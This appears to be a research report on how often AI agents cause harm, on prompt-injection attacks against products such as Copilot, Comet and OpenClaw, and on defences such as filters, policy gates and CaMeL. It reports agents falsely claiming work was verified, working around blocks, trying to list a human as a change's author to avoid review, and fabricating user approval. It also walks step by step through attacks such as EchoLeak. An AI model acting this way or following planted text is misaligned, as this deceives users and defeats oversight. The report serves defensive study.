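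The researchers counted 127 exposed API keys in about three weeks. A key counts as exposed even if nobody steals it, so this figure measures opportunities for theft. An agent can leak a key by including it in a command, because other users of a shared machine can often list running commands. The key may also remain in the command history, a log or a job's output, and an agent that later reads the log can copy it elsewhere.

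The logs also show where agents encounter text written by strangers. On the login nodes, 77.2 per cent of agent users had an agent that fetched something from outside:

| What the agent did | Share of agent users |
|---|---|
| Fetched code or packages from a code host or registry | 58.1% |
| Fetched or downloaded other web content | 37.5% |
| Searched the web | 15.6% |

The categories overlap, since one user's agent may do all three. On this cluster, planted instructions would therefore be more likely to reach an agent through a project's installation notes or set-up script than through a search result. This route is worrying because replaced scripts were the most successful attacks in APEX-Harm. But the percentages measure contact with outside material, and Zheng and colleagues don't report that any of it was hostile. Office workers' agents would probably encounter more email and fewer code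 packages.

Other limits apply to the whole study. The people who use agents may do different work from those who don't, and a monitor that checks five times a second misses very short commands. Most importantly, the logs contain commands but not the users' requests, so a log entry for Yue's deletions would look the same whether or not she had approved them.

### Failures inside Anthropic

Anthropic has both the requests and the actions for its own staff's sessions. For the Fable 5 card, it examined 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5. Claude searched the transcripts for clear, fixable problems and for mistakes a competent employee wouldn't make, and Anthropic then grouped the results. The card gives the size of five groups:

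| Failure | Uses out of 886 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 | 4.6% |
| Reported work as done or checked when it wasn't | 16 | 1.8% |
| Worked around a block instead of stopping | 9 | 1.0% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction or required step | 4 | 0.5% |
| Invented details it had never observed | 3 | 0.3% |

The most common failures were false or careless reports. In one case, an employee asked Claude to monitor a new software release. Claude checked for only one type of error, missed tens of thousands of errors with other names, and reported that everything looked healthy. In another, Claude said it had verified a revenue report "end-to-end" without running it, and the report failed as soon as the user tried it. Such mistakes can lead a user to skip a check that would have caught damage, even though they don't destroy anything directly.

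An example from the third group is closer to overreach. A proposed code change needed two human approvals because an agent had written it. Claude tried to record a human as the author so that one approval would be enough. It was following a note it had saved earlier in its memory files. A permission check blocked the attempt.

These shares come from a model judging transcripts of another version of itself, and Anthropic chose the examples partly because they were easy to understand. The sample also comes from AI developers, whose work differs from that of other users, such as bookkeepers. But the sample has a known total, so it can be used to calculate rates, unlike the accident reports.

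According to the same card, automated monitoring of most internal traffic, including test runs, found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions. The table gives a higher figure for the sample, in which 1 per cent of uses involved working around a block. The two figures may be compatible because the first, as with the monitoring of Opus 5, counts single responses from the model, and a long job contains many of them, although the detection methods also differed.

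Monitoring also found that the model sometimes invented approval. In one case it fabricated a message from the user confirming a change to an experiment, then made the change. An agent can therefore act without permission even when the harness has preserved every instruction. Anthropic says a later model, Mythos 5.1, is less likely to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task, but monitoring again found rare workarounds.

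SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding sessions over five months and that none triggered the highest severity level. If the monitor can detect the most severe events, this is good evidence that they were extremely rare among OpenAI's staff. It doesn't show how common less severe accidents were, and deleting a small company's database might not reach the top of a scale designed for an AI developer.

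### What users approve

A permission prompt should let the user stop an accident before it happens. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* discusses an earlier Anthropic figure of 93 per cent. Anthropic blames "approval fatigue", a term its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses to mean that people who see too many prompts stop reading them closely.

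A high approval rate doesn't prove this by itself. If only one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would still approve 99.9 per cent. The comparison with plans is more informative, because users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents before starting work. They evidently push back on the direction of the job, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a routine command.

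Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task. Partway through, Anthropic replaced one ordinary prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers were working on someone else's practice project and may have been less careful than with their own files, but the decline over the session fits the fatigue explanation.

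Many users avoid the prompts. In figures from before auto mode became the default in August 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and about 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. Nearly half had written a rule that allowed certain commands without a prompt, often any program in a language such as Python. The clean-up script that deleted the 48,218 files was written in Python, so it would have run without a prompt under such a rule. Even a user who saw a prompt would have spotted the danger only if they knew how Python treats junctions.

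### The missing denominator

Several organisations now collect accident reports. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data security and a product for controlling agents, so it benefits if customers see the problem as serious, though that doesn't make the cases false. A large collection can show which kinds of damage recur, but not how likely an accident is, because it doesn't count the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

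The rate would be about one in 53,000 if the 188 cases came from 10 million sessions, or one in 53 million if they came from 10 billion. The number of accidents is also uncertain, because companies have reasons to keep their failures quiet and many users never notice a wrongly changed figure or a leaked key. Dramatic cases such as PocketOS get more attention than dull ones, so collections may overrepresent them.

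Large logs can have the same problem if they include only suspicious sessions. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those in which the user approved actions manually, 6.3 per cent contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database. This figure can't be converted into a risk for users without the share of sessions flagged. If the systems flagged one session in a thousand, it would mean at least 63 such sessions per million, but if they flagged one in 100,000, it would mean fewer than one per million, plus any they missed.

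To estimate how often agents cause harm in everyday use, a developer would have to draw a random sample from all sessions and define harm in advance. Reviewers would need the user's request as well as the agent's commands to tell whether the user wanted something deleted. They would also need to check again some weeks later, because a missing file or altered invoice may go unnoticed at first. The developer should report results separately for each kind of access, because an agent that can only read mail poses a different risk from one that can delete it.

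The sample would have to be large. If serious accidents happened in one session in 10,000, a million sessions would contain about 100 of them, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20 per cent. An automated monitor would have to do most of the searching. If it wrongly flagged one harmless session in a thousand, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms alongside the 100 real accidents, so people would have to review everything it flagged.

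They would also have to review sessions the monitor hadn't flagged. If they reviewed 3,000 and found no harm, the rate of missed accidents could still be as high as one in 1,000, ten times the rate they were trying to measure. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 reviews. Anthropic and OpenAI already have the sessions and the monitors, so the main obstacles are the cost of human reviews, the privacy of customers whose work the reviewers would read, and the companies' possible reluctance to publish the result.

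## Product vulnerabilities and attacks seen in the wild

A report of an attack on an AI agent can mean that a researcher showed a product could be attacked, that an investigator found hostile text on a live website or in real email, or that a person or company lost data or money because an agent followed such text. There is plenty of evidence for the first two and very little for the third.

### Researchers break into products

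The best-known demonstration is EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's email and files to answer employees' questions. The security company Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack worked:

1. An outsider sends an employee an email that reads like ordinary business correspondence but contains instructions for the assistant.
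2. The employee later asks Copilot about company matters, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and adds an image to its answer, with confidential data written into the image's web address.
4. The program that displays the answer fetches the image automatically, which delivers the data to the attacker.

The email attack on Copilot didn't require the employee to click on anything. It got past a classifier meant to detect injections, a filter that removed outside links and a rule about which sites could supply images. The image rule failed because a Microsoft service on the approved list would fetch URLs on other sites. The attacker also used the email to tell Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

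According to Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, the attack could have leaked anything in Copilot's context, and the default settings left customers exposed. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the details became public, and told Fortune (2025) that no customers had been affected. Microsoft didn't explain in its statement how it knew this, but any stolen data would have passed through one of its own services, so it may have had records to check.

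In July 2025, Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, reported a similar weakness in Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity with a built-in agent. They work for Brave, which makes a rival browser. In their demonstration, a user asks Comet to summarise a Reddit page where an attacker has hidden instructions in a comment. The agent looks up the user's email address in their Perplexity account, requests a one-time password, reads it in the user's Gmail and posts the address and password in a reply to the comment. The attacker can then take over the Perplexity account.

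Perplexity issued a fix within two days, but it was incomplete. A later fix seemed to work, and Brave published the details on 20 August, then found in further tests that attacks of this kind were still possible. Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (October 2025) describes another way to attack Comet and a way to attack a browser called Fellou.

Snyk's *Your Clawdbot (OpenClaw) AI Assistant Has Shell Access* describes a simpler demonstration on OpenClaw by the company's researcher Luca Beurer-Kellner. He wrote to his own assistant from an unfamiliar address, claiming to be himself, and asked for details of a configuration file that holds API keys and other secrets. The assistant asked him whether it should answer, and sent the reply after he agreed.

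Beurer-Kellner knew what he was approving and had tuned the assistant to be eager, so the demonstration doesn't show that a typical owner would have approved the reply. Only the approval step could have stopped it, and Snyk notes that some owners have set up their assistants to answer mail without that step.

All three demonstrations met Willison's three conditions for data theft.

| Product | Private data | Untrusted text | Way out | What closed it, or could have |
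|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Company email and files | An outsider's email | An automatic image request | Microsoft restricted links and images, which narrowed the way out |
| Comet | Accounts the user was logged in to | A comment on Reddit | A public reply | Perplexity blocked the demonstrated attack, but related ones still worked |
| OpenClaw | A file of keys and tokens | An email from an unfamiliar address | An email reply | The owner could have refused to send the reply |

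None of the fixes removed a condition entirely. Copilot still has to read outside mail and internal files to be useful. Aim Security points out that a company can set Copilot to ignore external email, which removes the untrusted text, but a bookkeeper who needs help with suppliers' invoices couldn't use that setting.

Such demonstrations have become common. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counts four research teams that broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Aim Security and Snyk sell protection, and Brave promotes its own browser, but their commercial interests matter little here because a working attack proves that the vulnerability exists. The demonstrations can't show how many attempts failed first, or whether any criminal has carried out such an attack.

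### Planted text on the web

To find out what real attackers are doing, Google searched for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. It published the study in April 2026. A program first looked for phrases typical of injections. Google then used its Gemini model to judge whether each phrase was out of place on its page, and people reviewed the results. The last two steps were necessary because most of the phrase matches were in articles about prompt injection.

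The remaining texts included pranks, requests to add context to summaries, and attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. A small number were attempts to steal data, and others were instructions for the agent to delete the user's files. Google thought most of the people who wrote these malicious texts were experimenting or joking, and found few signs of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

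Google reported that the number of malicious prompt injections rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave neither the total number of injections nor the share that was malicious, so the rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, report the missing totals for an earlier snapshot. They and a fourth researcher searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for nearly 4,000 phrases and found 12,075 genuine injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The pages belonged to only 285 hosts (roughly, websites). Two other search services brought the total to 15,387 injections.

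Site operators placed 80.6 per cent of the injections in the Common Crawl sample, while comments and other user posts accounted for only 1.8 per cent. Many operators seem to want to interfere with the programs that copy their pages. The most common text is a request for random numbers. About 4,000 injections are meant to protect content, 3,000 to identify AI visitors and 1,500 to influence what a model writes about someone or something. Most of the injections are in parts of a page that people never see.

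Khodayari and colleagues also asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of these texts, with each page in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 per cent. The rate was highest for small models reading plain text, at 8 per cent. With the full server response, it was 0.2 per cent, partly because the input was so long that some models failed before producing a summary. None of the models had tools, so the test measured whether they obeyed the text, not whether an agent would have done damage.

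Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against these attacks, gave a more alarming account in March 2026. It describes twelve cases on live websites. One page had instructions for agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, and another had instructions to buy running shoes. A third, which Unit 42 considers a scam, advertised "military glasses" and contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the ad. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed ad reviewer.

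By its count, 28.6 per cent of the injections tried to produce irrelevant output and 14.2 per cent tried to destroy data. It doesn't give the total number of injections, and its text and chart give different figures for the share meant to get content past moderators (9.5 or 5.5 per cent). It grades severity by what the injection asks for, so it rates a line in a page's code telling an AI to delete its database as "critical", although Google considers a similar instruction to delete files unlikely to work. The two companies may be describing much the same material, with Google judging it by how likely it is to work rather than by its intent.

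*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, from the security vendor Forcepoint, reports attempts to commit fraud and steal API keys. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. However, Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites, which it takes as a sign of organised tooling.

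All of these searches look for well-known phrases, so they find mainly crude attacks. The EchoLeak email was worded like a request to a human colleague so that Microsoft's classifier wouldn't recognise it, and a phrase search might have missed it too. Common Crawl also contains no private email, and a hostile site can show its planted text only to AI agents and send the archive a clean page.

Injected text can also come from a service the user has good reason to trust. In December 2026, a developer found that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool was returning error messages with instructions for his AI agent. The agent was told to provide his login name, his public network address, its task and its operating instructions, among other things (The Hacker News, *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents*, 2026). The company said this was a countermeasure against suspected automated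 abuse and that it would stop sending such prompts. The developer supplied nothing, and there is no sign that any agent complied. A filter that trusts known suppliers would have let the messages through because they came from Alibaba Cloud's own servers.

### Email and tools for sale

Email matters more than public web pages to someone like the bookkeeper, but outsiders can't search it as they can the web, so most of the evidence comes from companies that filter their customers' mail. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises an October report by one of these companies, Barracuda, on a campaign that targeted both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. The visible part of the email offered a password-protected attachment. Hidden text could make the assistant describe the message as legitimate or urgent to a recipient who might otherwise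 have ignored it.

An assistant that can only read mail is enough for this attack, because the person does the damage by opening the attachment. The agent needs no access to private files and no way to send anything out, so Willison's conditions don't cover it. Barracuda also describes an invoice email with a hidden request to add a false "priority action" to the summary, in this case a change to a supplier's payment details. This is similar to the fraudulent invoice in the bookkeeper's example. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was or whether anyone had fallen for it.

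Another vendor, Proofpoint, has seen real messages of this kind. Daniel Rapp of Proofpoint told IEEE Spectrum that some emails have two completely different versions, one that the mail program displays and an invisible plain-text one with instructions for an AI system.

Criminals can now buy tools that plant instructions for AI agents in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* examines such tools, which are advertised on closed forums at prices starting around $150 a month. The calendar version may be the most troublesome, because some calendars add an invitation before the user accepts it, and an agent that summarises the day's meetings will then read the planted text. In Proofpoint's example, the text also includes an instruction to delete the planted instructions afterwards.

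Some of the products may not work. Proofpoint doubts that an agent would process the instructions in one of the PDF files, because of where the tool puts them. In August 2026, Proofpoint told Cybersecurity Dive that the sellers and buyers were still testing and that it had found no specific attacks using these tools. The same article covers a report by the security firm Trellix on criminal AI services, most of which help people break into computers and aren't designed to hijack someone else's agent.

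### The search for victims

None of these investigations identifies a person or company that lost something because an agent obeyed planted text. The security company Zscaler came closest to checking for victims. It found websites designed to make agents pay small sums in cryptocurrency. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes one that posed as the download page for a Python software library. The page contained hidden instructions for visiting agents to pay a "licence fee" of 0.0012 ether, a few dollars at most.

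Payments in ether are public, so Zscaler could check the attacker's wallet. The wallet had received some money, but no payment matched the sum requested. This suggests that the page had not yet tricked an agent into paying, though one could have paid a different sum or used another wallet. But when Zscaler gave an agent a payment tool and ran it on 26 models in a sandbox, four of them paid: two older Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

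OpenClaw's users have faced a more concrete danger from skills, which can contain code as well as instructions. Anyone could contribute to the public collection, and some contributors published skills that installed data-stealing malware. Snyk had described this possibility in January 2026, noting that a skill can add text to the model's context and include instructions to install further software.

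Whether this counts as prompt injection depends on how the malware gets in. If the agent downloads a program because of instructions in the skill's text, it is prompt injection, since a third party's instructions have steered the agent. If the owner follows those instructions and runs the installer, it is social engineering. If the skill's own code contains the malware, the attack can work without the model following any hostile instruction, much as with the replaced scripts in APEX-Harm.

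In all three cases the owner chose to install the skill, and once the malware is running it can steal passwords without the model's help. Malicious skills are therefore good evidence of software supply chain risk to people who use agents, but much weaker evidence that a stranger's email or web page can take over an agent in practice. OpenClaw's documentation, as quoted by Snyk, tells owners to treat skill folders as trusted code, but a skill can look like a page of advice, and many owners aren't programmers.

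Attacks on an agent's memory also seem rare outside research. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security firm Conscia, said in November 2026 that security researchers were still the main people demonstrating the technique. His view carries some weight because his firm would benefit from making the threat sound worse. But he also said that such an attack may leave no malware or stolen password for ordinary security controls to find, and that the false memory may have no effect until weeks later.

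### Few successes or few discoveries

There are two main explanations for the shortage of confirmed victims: few attacks succeed, or few people notice the ones that do.

On the public web, the first explanation looks stronger. Suppose 100,000 agents each read 100 pages a day, and injections were as common on those pages as in the sample Khodayari and colleagues searched. Together, the agents would read about 80 injected pages a day. If they followed the injected text 1.6 per cent of the time, as the models in the summary test did, about one injection a day would succeed across all 100,000 agents, and most of those successes would produce nothing worse than random numbers. Real agents don't pick pages at random, and an attacker can push a page up the search results, as the attacker behind the false Python library did. Even so, with so few serious attempts, there would be few victims to find.

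Proofpoint suggests that criminals haven't moved on to attacking agents in large numbers because deceiving people still works so well. The leading models have also become much harder to hijack with planted text, at least in developers' own tests.

The second explanation is harder to dismiss for email. A well-made attack hides itself, as EchoLeak did, and the agent acts under the user's own valid login. If a criminal later used a stolen password, an investigator might reasonably blame ordinary phishing. A company that discovered the cause might prefer not to publish it. Even if there had been several hundred victims, there might be no publicly known cases.

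Decoy mailboxes could help separate the two explanations. Researchers could give ordinary agents thousands of realistic mailboxes containing fake passwords that raise an alarm when anyone tries them. If 10,000 of these mailboxes ran for a year without an alarm, the true rate of this kind of theft would probably be below about three per 10,000 mailboxes a year. This estimate would apply only if the decoys attracted the same attackers as real mailboxes, and it would not cover thefts where the criminal never tried the password.

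The companies that run hosted agents could learn more from their own records. They could search past sessions for text planted by attackers and check whether the agents that read it went on to serve the user or the attacker. If thousands of agents read hostile text and almost none acted on it, the attacks are failing. If a noticeable number acted on it and their users never complained, there are victims who don't know they were attacked. The search would have to cover more than familiar phrases, perhaps by starting from suspicious actions, such as a message to an address the user had never written to, and tracing back to what the agent had read beforehand.

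## Tests of protective measures

Protective measures act at different points in the agent loop. Filters remove hostile text before the model reads it, training changes how the model responds to it, and gates, sandboxes and logins with limited permissions restrict what the agent can do afterwards. A test of any of these measures needs to report both how many attacks still succeed and how much of the user's work the agent still finishes, because an agent that refused every request would resist every attack but do none of the work.

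### Training the model

Developers harden a model by collecting attacks that work on it and training it to continue the user's task despite them. Automated tools find these attacks, so a tool that finds more of them should produce a stronger defence. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm, tested that assumption.

Researchers ran two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against small open models on 560 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal. Against the model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75 per cent of the pairings and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39 per cent and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained copies of each model on each collection of attacks, using either imitation or reinforcement learning. In imitation, the model learns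 to copy the actions it took when no attack was present. In reinforcement learning, it receives a reward for finishing the user's task without doing the attacker's.

Finally, they attacked every copy on 40 other tasks with three kinds of attack that were absent from its training. Two of these revised their text in up to 250 attempts. The table gives the number of these 40 tasks on which the most successful of the three attacks worked. The last column is for a third attack tool, which He and colleagues built.

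| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four rows. Only the first gap is large, at 47.5 against 27.5 per cent. The others are one or two tasks wide and could easily be chance. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* reports that the researchers picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the percentages apply to known weak spots, not ordinary use. Still, a developer who advertises thousands of successful test attacks has said little about how well the trained model will resist new ones.

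He and colleagues think the attack tools get stuck. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it earns its reward by repeating the trick in new words. PIPETTE pays for new tricks instead:

1. A language model describes how each successful attack redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers.
2. An algorithm reduces these descriptions to a short dictionary of basic strategies.
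3. Each new attack earns an extra reward of S × (1 − E). S is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it failed, and E runs from 0 to 1 according to how fully the dictionary explains the attack.
4. The tool rebuilds the dictionary at intervals, so a strategy stops paying once it is familiar.

The second half of PIPETTE trains the agent. Before acting, the model must check whether the latest tool result contains an instruction and whether each planned call serves a goal the user authorised. Training with only a pass-or-fail score for the whole task can make a model give up whenever something looks suspicious, so PIPETTE also scores each token. It compares the token's probability when the model is told to ignore the planted text with its probability when the model is told to obey it, and rewards tokens that are more likely when the model is told to ignore it.

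After training, the stronger of the two searches found a working attack on 5 per cent of the 40 tasks for Qwen3.6-27B, down from 70 per cent, and on 10 per cent for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, down from 92.5 per cent. Ordinary work didn't suffer much. When not under attack, Qwen3-4B finished 65.0 per cent of tasks, compared with 61.9 per cent before training, whereas imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks had cut Llama's rate from 40.2 to 15.5 per cent. But the attacker was a small model, and He and colleagues say a bigger budget might break more tasks. They also collected training examples by attacking only the original model, so they didn't explore any weakness that the training introduced.

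This training addresses only injection. He and colleagues did not test whether it makes an agent less likely to guess which folder to delete and get it wrong. It may not help against replaced scripts, because a user who asks the agent to run one has authorised that call.

### Filters on incoming text

A filter is a separate, usually small classifier that examines each tool result before the model receives it. If the filter flags an email, the harness typically discards the whole email. He et al. compared two filters with other defences on Qwen3-4B, using five fixed attacks. CaMeL, discussed further below, is a design that keeps untrusted text away from planning.

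| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User's task finished under attack | User's task finished without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool result | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.7% | 37.1% | 57.7% |
| PIPETTE | 0.5% | 57.9% | 65.0% |

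PromptGuard did not reduce this model's performance on tasks without an attack. Against text that imitates the markers a harness puts between messages, it let through only 0.24 per cent of attacks. But the agent finished the user's task only 16.2 per cent of the time, compared with 31.9 per cent with no defence and 58.1 per cent with PIPETTE, because the filter removed the data along with the attack. Someone who could get a suspicious line into a rival supplier's invoice could exploit this to keep the invoice from being paid.

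Filters also depend on having been trained on similar text. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, used 461,640 attack submissions from a public challenge, which Microsoft released in two phases. They scored detectors by F1, which combines missed attacks and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. A detector predicting which emails would get past the challenge's defences scored 0.82 on a random sample of the same data, but 0.46 when trained on the first phase and tested on the second. The score for predicting which emails would trigger a tool call dropped from 0.53 to 0.08.

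False alarms were easier to fix. One detector flagged 65.2 per cent of harmless texts that contained suspicious-looking words. After Hashmi and colleagues added such texts to its training data, it flagged 0.6 per cent. Legitimate instructions are harder to handle. For *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) built 60 tasks in which the agent has to follow a helpful outside instruction, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. With either of two filters, PIGuard and ProtectAI, the agent finished almost none of them. Invoices contain many such instructions, such as to quote a payment reference or send queries to a particular address.

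The most persuasive attacks may contain nothing that a filter can detect. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a message that reads like a colleague's follow-up about a restructuring and that worked in half of the tests. OpenAI argues that detecting such a message is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Filters also do not help when an agent overreaches or leaks data with no hostile text present.

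### Policy gates and judge models

A policy gate checks an agent's actions without changing the text it reads. Zhao and colleagues tested one with two layers on their OpenClaw installation. The first layer searches incoming text for six families of familiar attack phrases. The second examines every proposed tool call, including its arguments and destination, and allows it, blocks it or sends it to a human. If several rules apply, the gate follows the strictest. One rule depends on the session's history. Once the agent has opened something sensitive, any later call that could move data out needs review, which catches a leak made of two steps that are each harmless alone.

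Without the gate, 27.2 per cent of the 169 attacks worked on GPT-5.3-Codex, and with it none did. On 123 ordinary tasks, the gate sent 8 of 899 tool calls for review and blocked 1. These nine interruptions affected at most 7 per cent of the tasks. Zhao and colleagues did not report whether the gate changed how much work the agent finished.

The zero probably overstates the protection a firm would get from writing its own rules. For the test, Zhao and colleagues wrote seven extra rules that closely match the attackers' goals, covering wallet material, firewall settings, email, sensitive documents, credentials, outside sharing and system configuration. They acknowledge that the policy was tailored to these attacks. A firm wouldn't have the list of attacks and might well leave something out, such as the spreadsheet that holds suppliers' bank details.

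The interruption rate has the same weakness, because the seven rules did not cover many of the tools used in the ordinary tasks. One rule typically sends calls that read, search or send email for review, so it would often interrupt an agent that mainly handles email, such as a bookkeeper's. The test also counted an attack as stopped if the call was sent to a human for review, although users of Claude Code approve nearly all the permission prompts they get.

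Writing good rules becomes harder as the agent gains tools. Li and colleagues found that Progent, a gate that adjusts tool permissions during a task, lost much of its usefulness on their tasks, which offered 33 tools on average. One way round this is to have a second model judge each call against the user's request, with no rules at all. Shaw compared this with two simpler gates on GPT-5.6 Terra:

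| Gate | Attacks that succeeded (of 43) | Ordinary tasks that failed (of 52) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 |
| Fixed checks on each call's arguments | 1 | 3 |
| Only the tools the request seems to need | 0 | 3 |
| Second model as judge | 1 | 6 |

The judge missed the only attack that worked and blocked 6 per cent of legitimate calls. Shaw acknowledges that with only one successful attack to stop, no gate could have shown a convincing benefit, and that two extra failed tasks could be chance. He also warns that testing a judge at its default setting mostly measures where somebody set the threshold between allowing and blocking. In Anthropic's browser tests, the auto mode, where a classifier reviews the agent's actions, stopped nearly every attack, so this result doesn't show that judges are ineffective in general.

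A gate checks an agent's actions regardless of their cause, so it can stop overreach and careless leaks as well as injections. It can't stop a wrong action that looks like a right one. For example, a rule that lets the agent enter totals in a ledger also lets it enter false ones.

### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

Another approach takes for granted that hostile text will sometimes sway a model, and makes sure that the model reading the text has no power to act. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the assistant into two models for this purpose. Google DeepMind developed the idea into CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", which Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains in detail. Suppose the bookkeeper asks for a draft query to every supplier whose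 invoice doesn't match its order:

1. A planning model receives the request and descriptions of the tools, but no emails or files. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the new invoices, extract each order number and total, look up the order, compare, and draft a query if the totals differ.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the results as variables whose contents the planning model never receives.
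3. Where the program needs something read, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value in the format the program asked for, such as a number.
4. The interpreter tags each value. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes, the tags record where a value came from and who may read it. A value derived from an email inherits the email's tags.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags on the arguments and allows or denies the call. The system can also ask the user, for example when a message would go to an unfamiliar address.

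If an invoice contains a hidden request to send the firm's correspondence to an outsider, the text reaches only the quarantined model. The program has no step that searches for correspondence, and nothing in the invoice can add one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent's tool calls follow a plan made only from the user's request and other trusted information. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the attacker words the messages or how many arrive.

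It covers which actions the plan contains, but not the values used in them. Hostile text can make the quarantined model return a wrong total, and in Willison's original design it could also supply a false email address, sending the right document to the wrong person. The tags and policies are meant to prevent this. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof for an example of this kind, in which private notes can leak through a reply if there are no tags. Adding tags prevents any leak, whatever the quarantined model does, unless the attacker can see the contents of refused requests.

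In the comparison on Qwen3-4B, CaMeL lowered the share of ordinary tasks finished from 61.9 to 57.7 per cent. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than filters and prompt-based defences. Someone also has to write its policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says this makes him nervous.

The bigger drawback is that CaMeL does poorly on tasks that nobody can plan in advance. Li and colleagues note that only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark behind most of CaMeL's good results, require the agent to change its plan based on what it finds. All of the tasks in AgentDyn do, and CaMeL's completion rate dropped severely there. CaMeL's design prevents it from carrying out a request to "work through the to-do list in this file", because the actions themselves are written in untrusted text. Much of a terminal agent's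 work is similar, since the next command often depends on the last error message.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tried to recover some of this lost performance for agents that click through a graphical interface. Their planner writes a branch for every situation it can anticipate, about 40 per plan compared with about four in AgentDojo. The resulting agents kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still display a fake cookie notice to steer the agent into a branch that the planner had written for real notices.

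The guarantee also fails when several protected agents work together. In a test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, one agent read job applications from a database, and a second passed a summary to a third, which was supposed to send it to a colleague. The summary contained an instruction planted in the database. Because the third agent's planner received the summary as part of its request, the agent also sent the applicants' data to an outside address. Passing instructions and data through separate channels prevented this. On the group's larger benchmark, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when CaMeL protected each agent individually, and none with the separate channels. The separate channels made agents less useful, though only modestly for the strongest models.

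CaMeL does not protect against a planning model that misinterprets a user's request. If the model takes "clear out the old invoices" as permission to delete them, the interpreter will delete them unless a policy forbids it.

### Checking outgoing links

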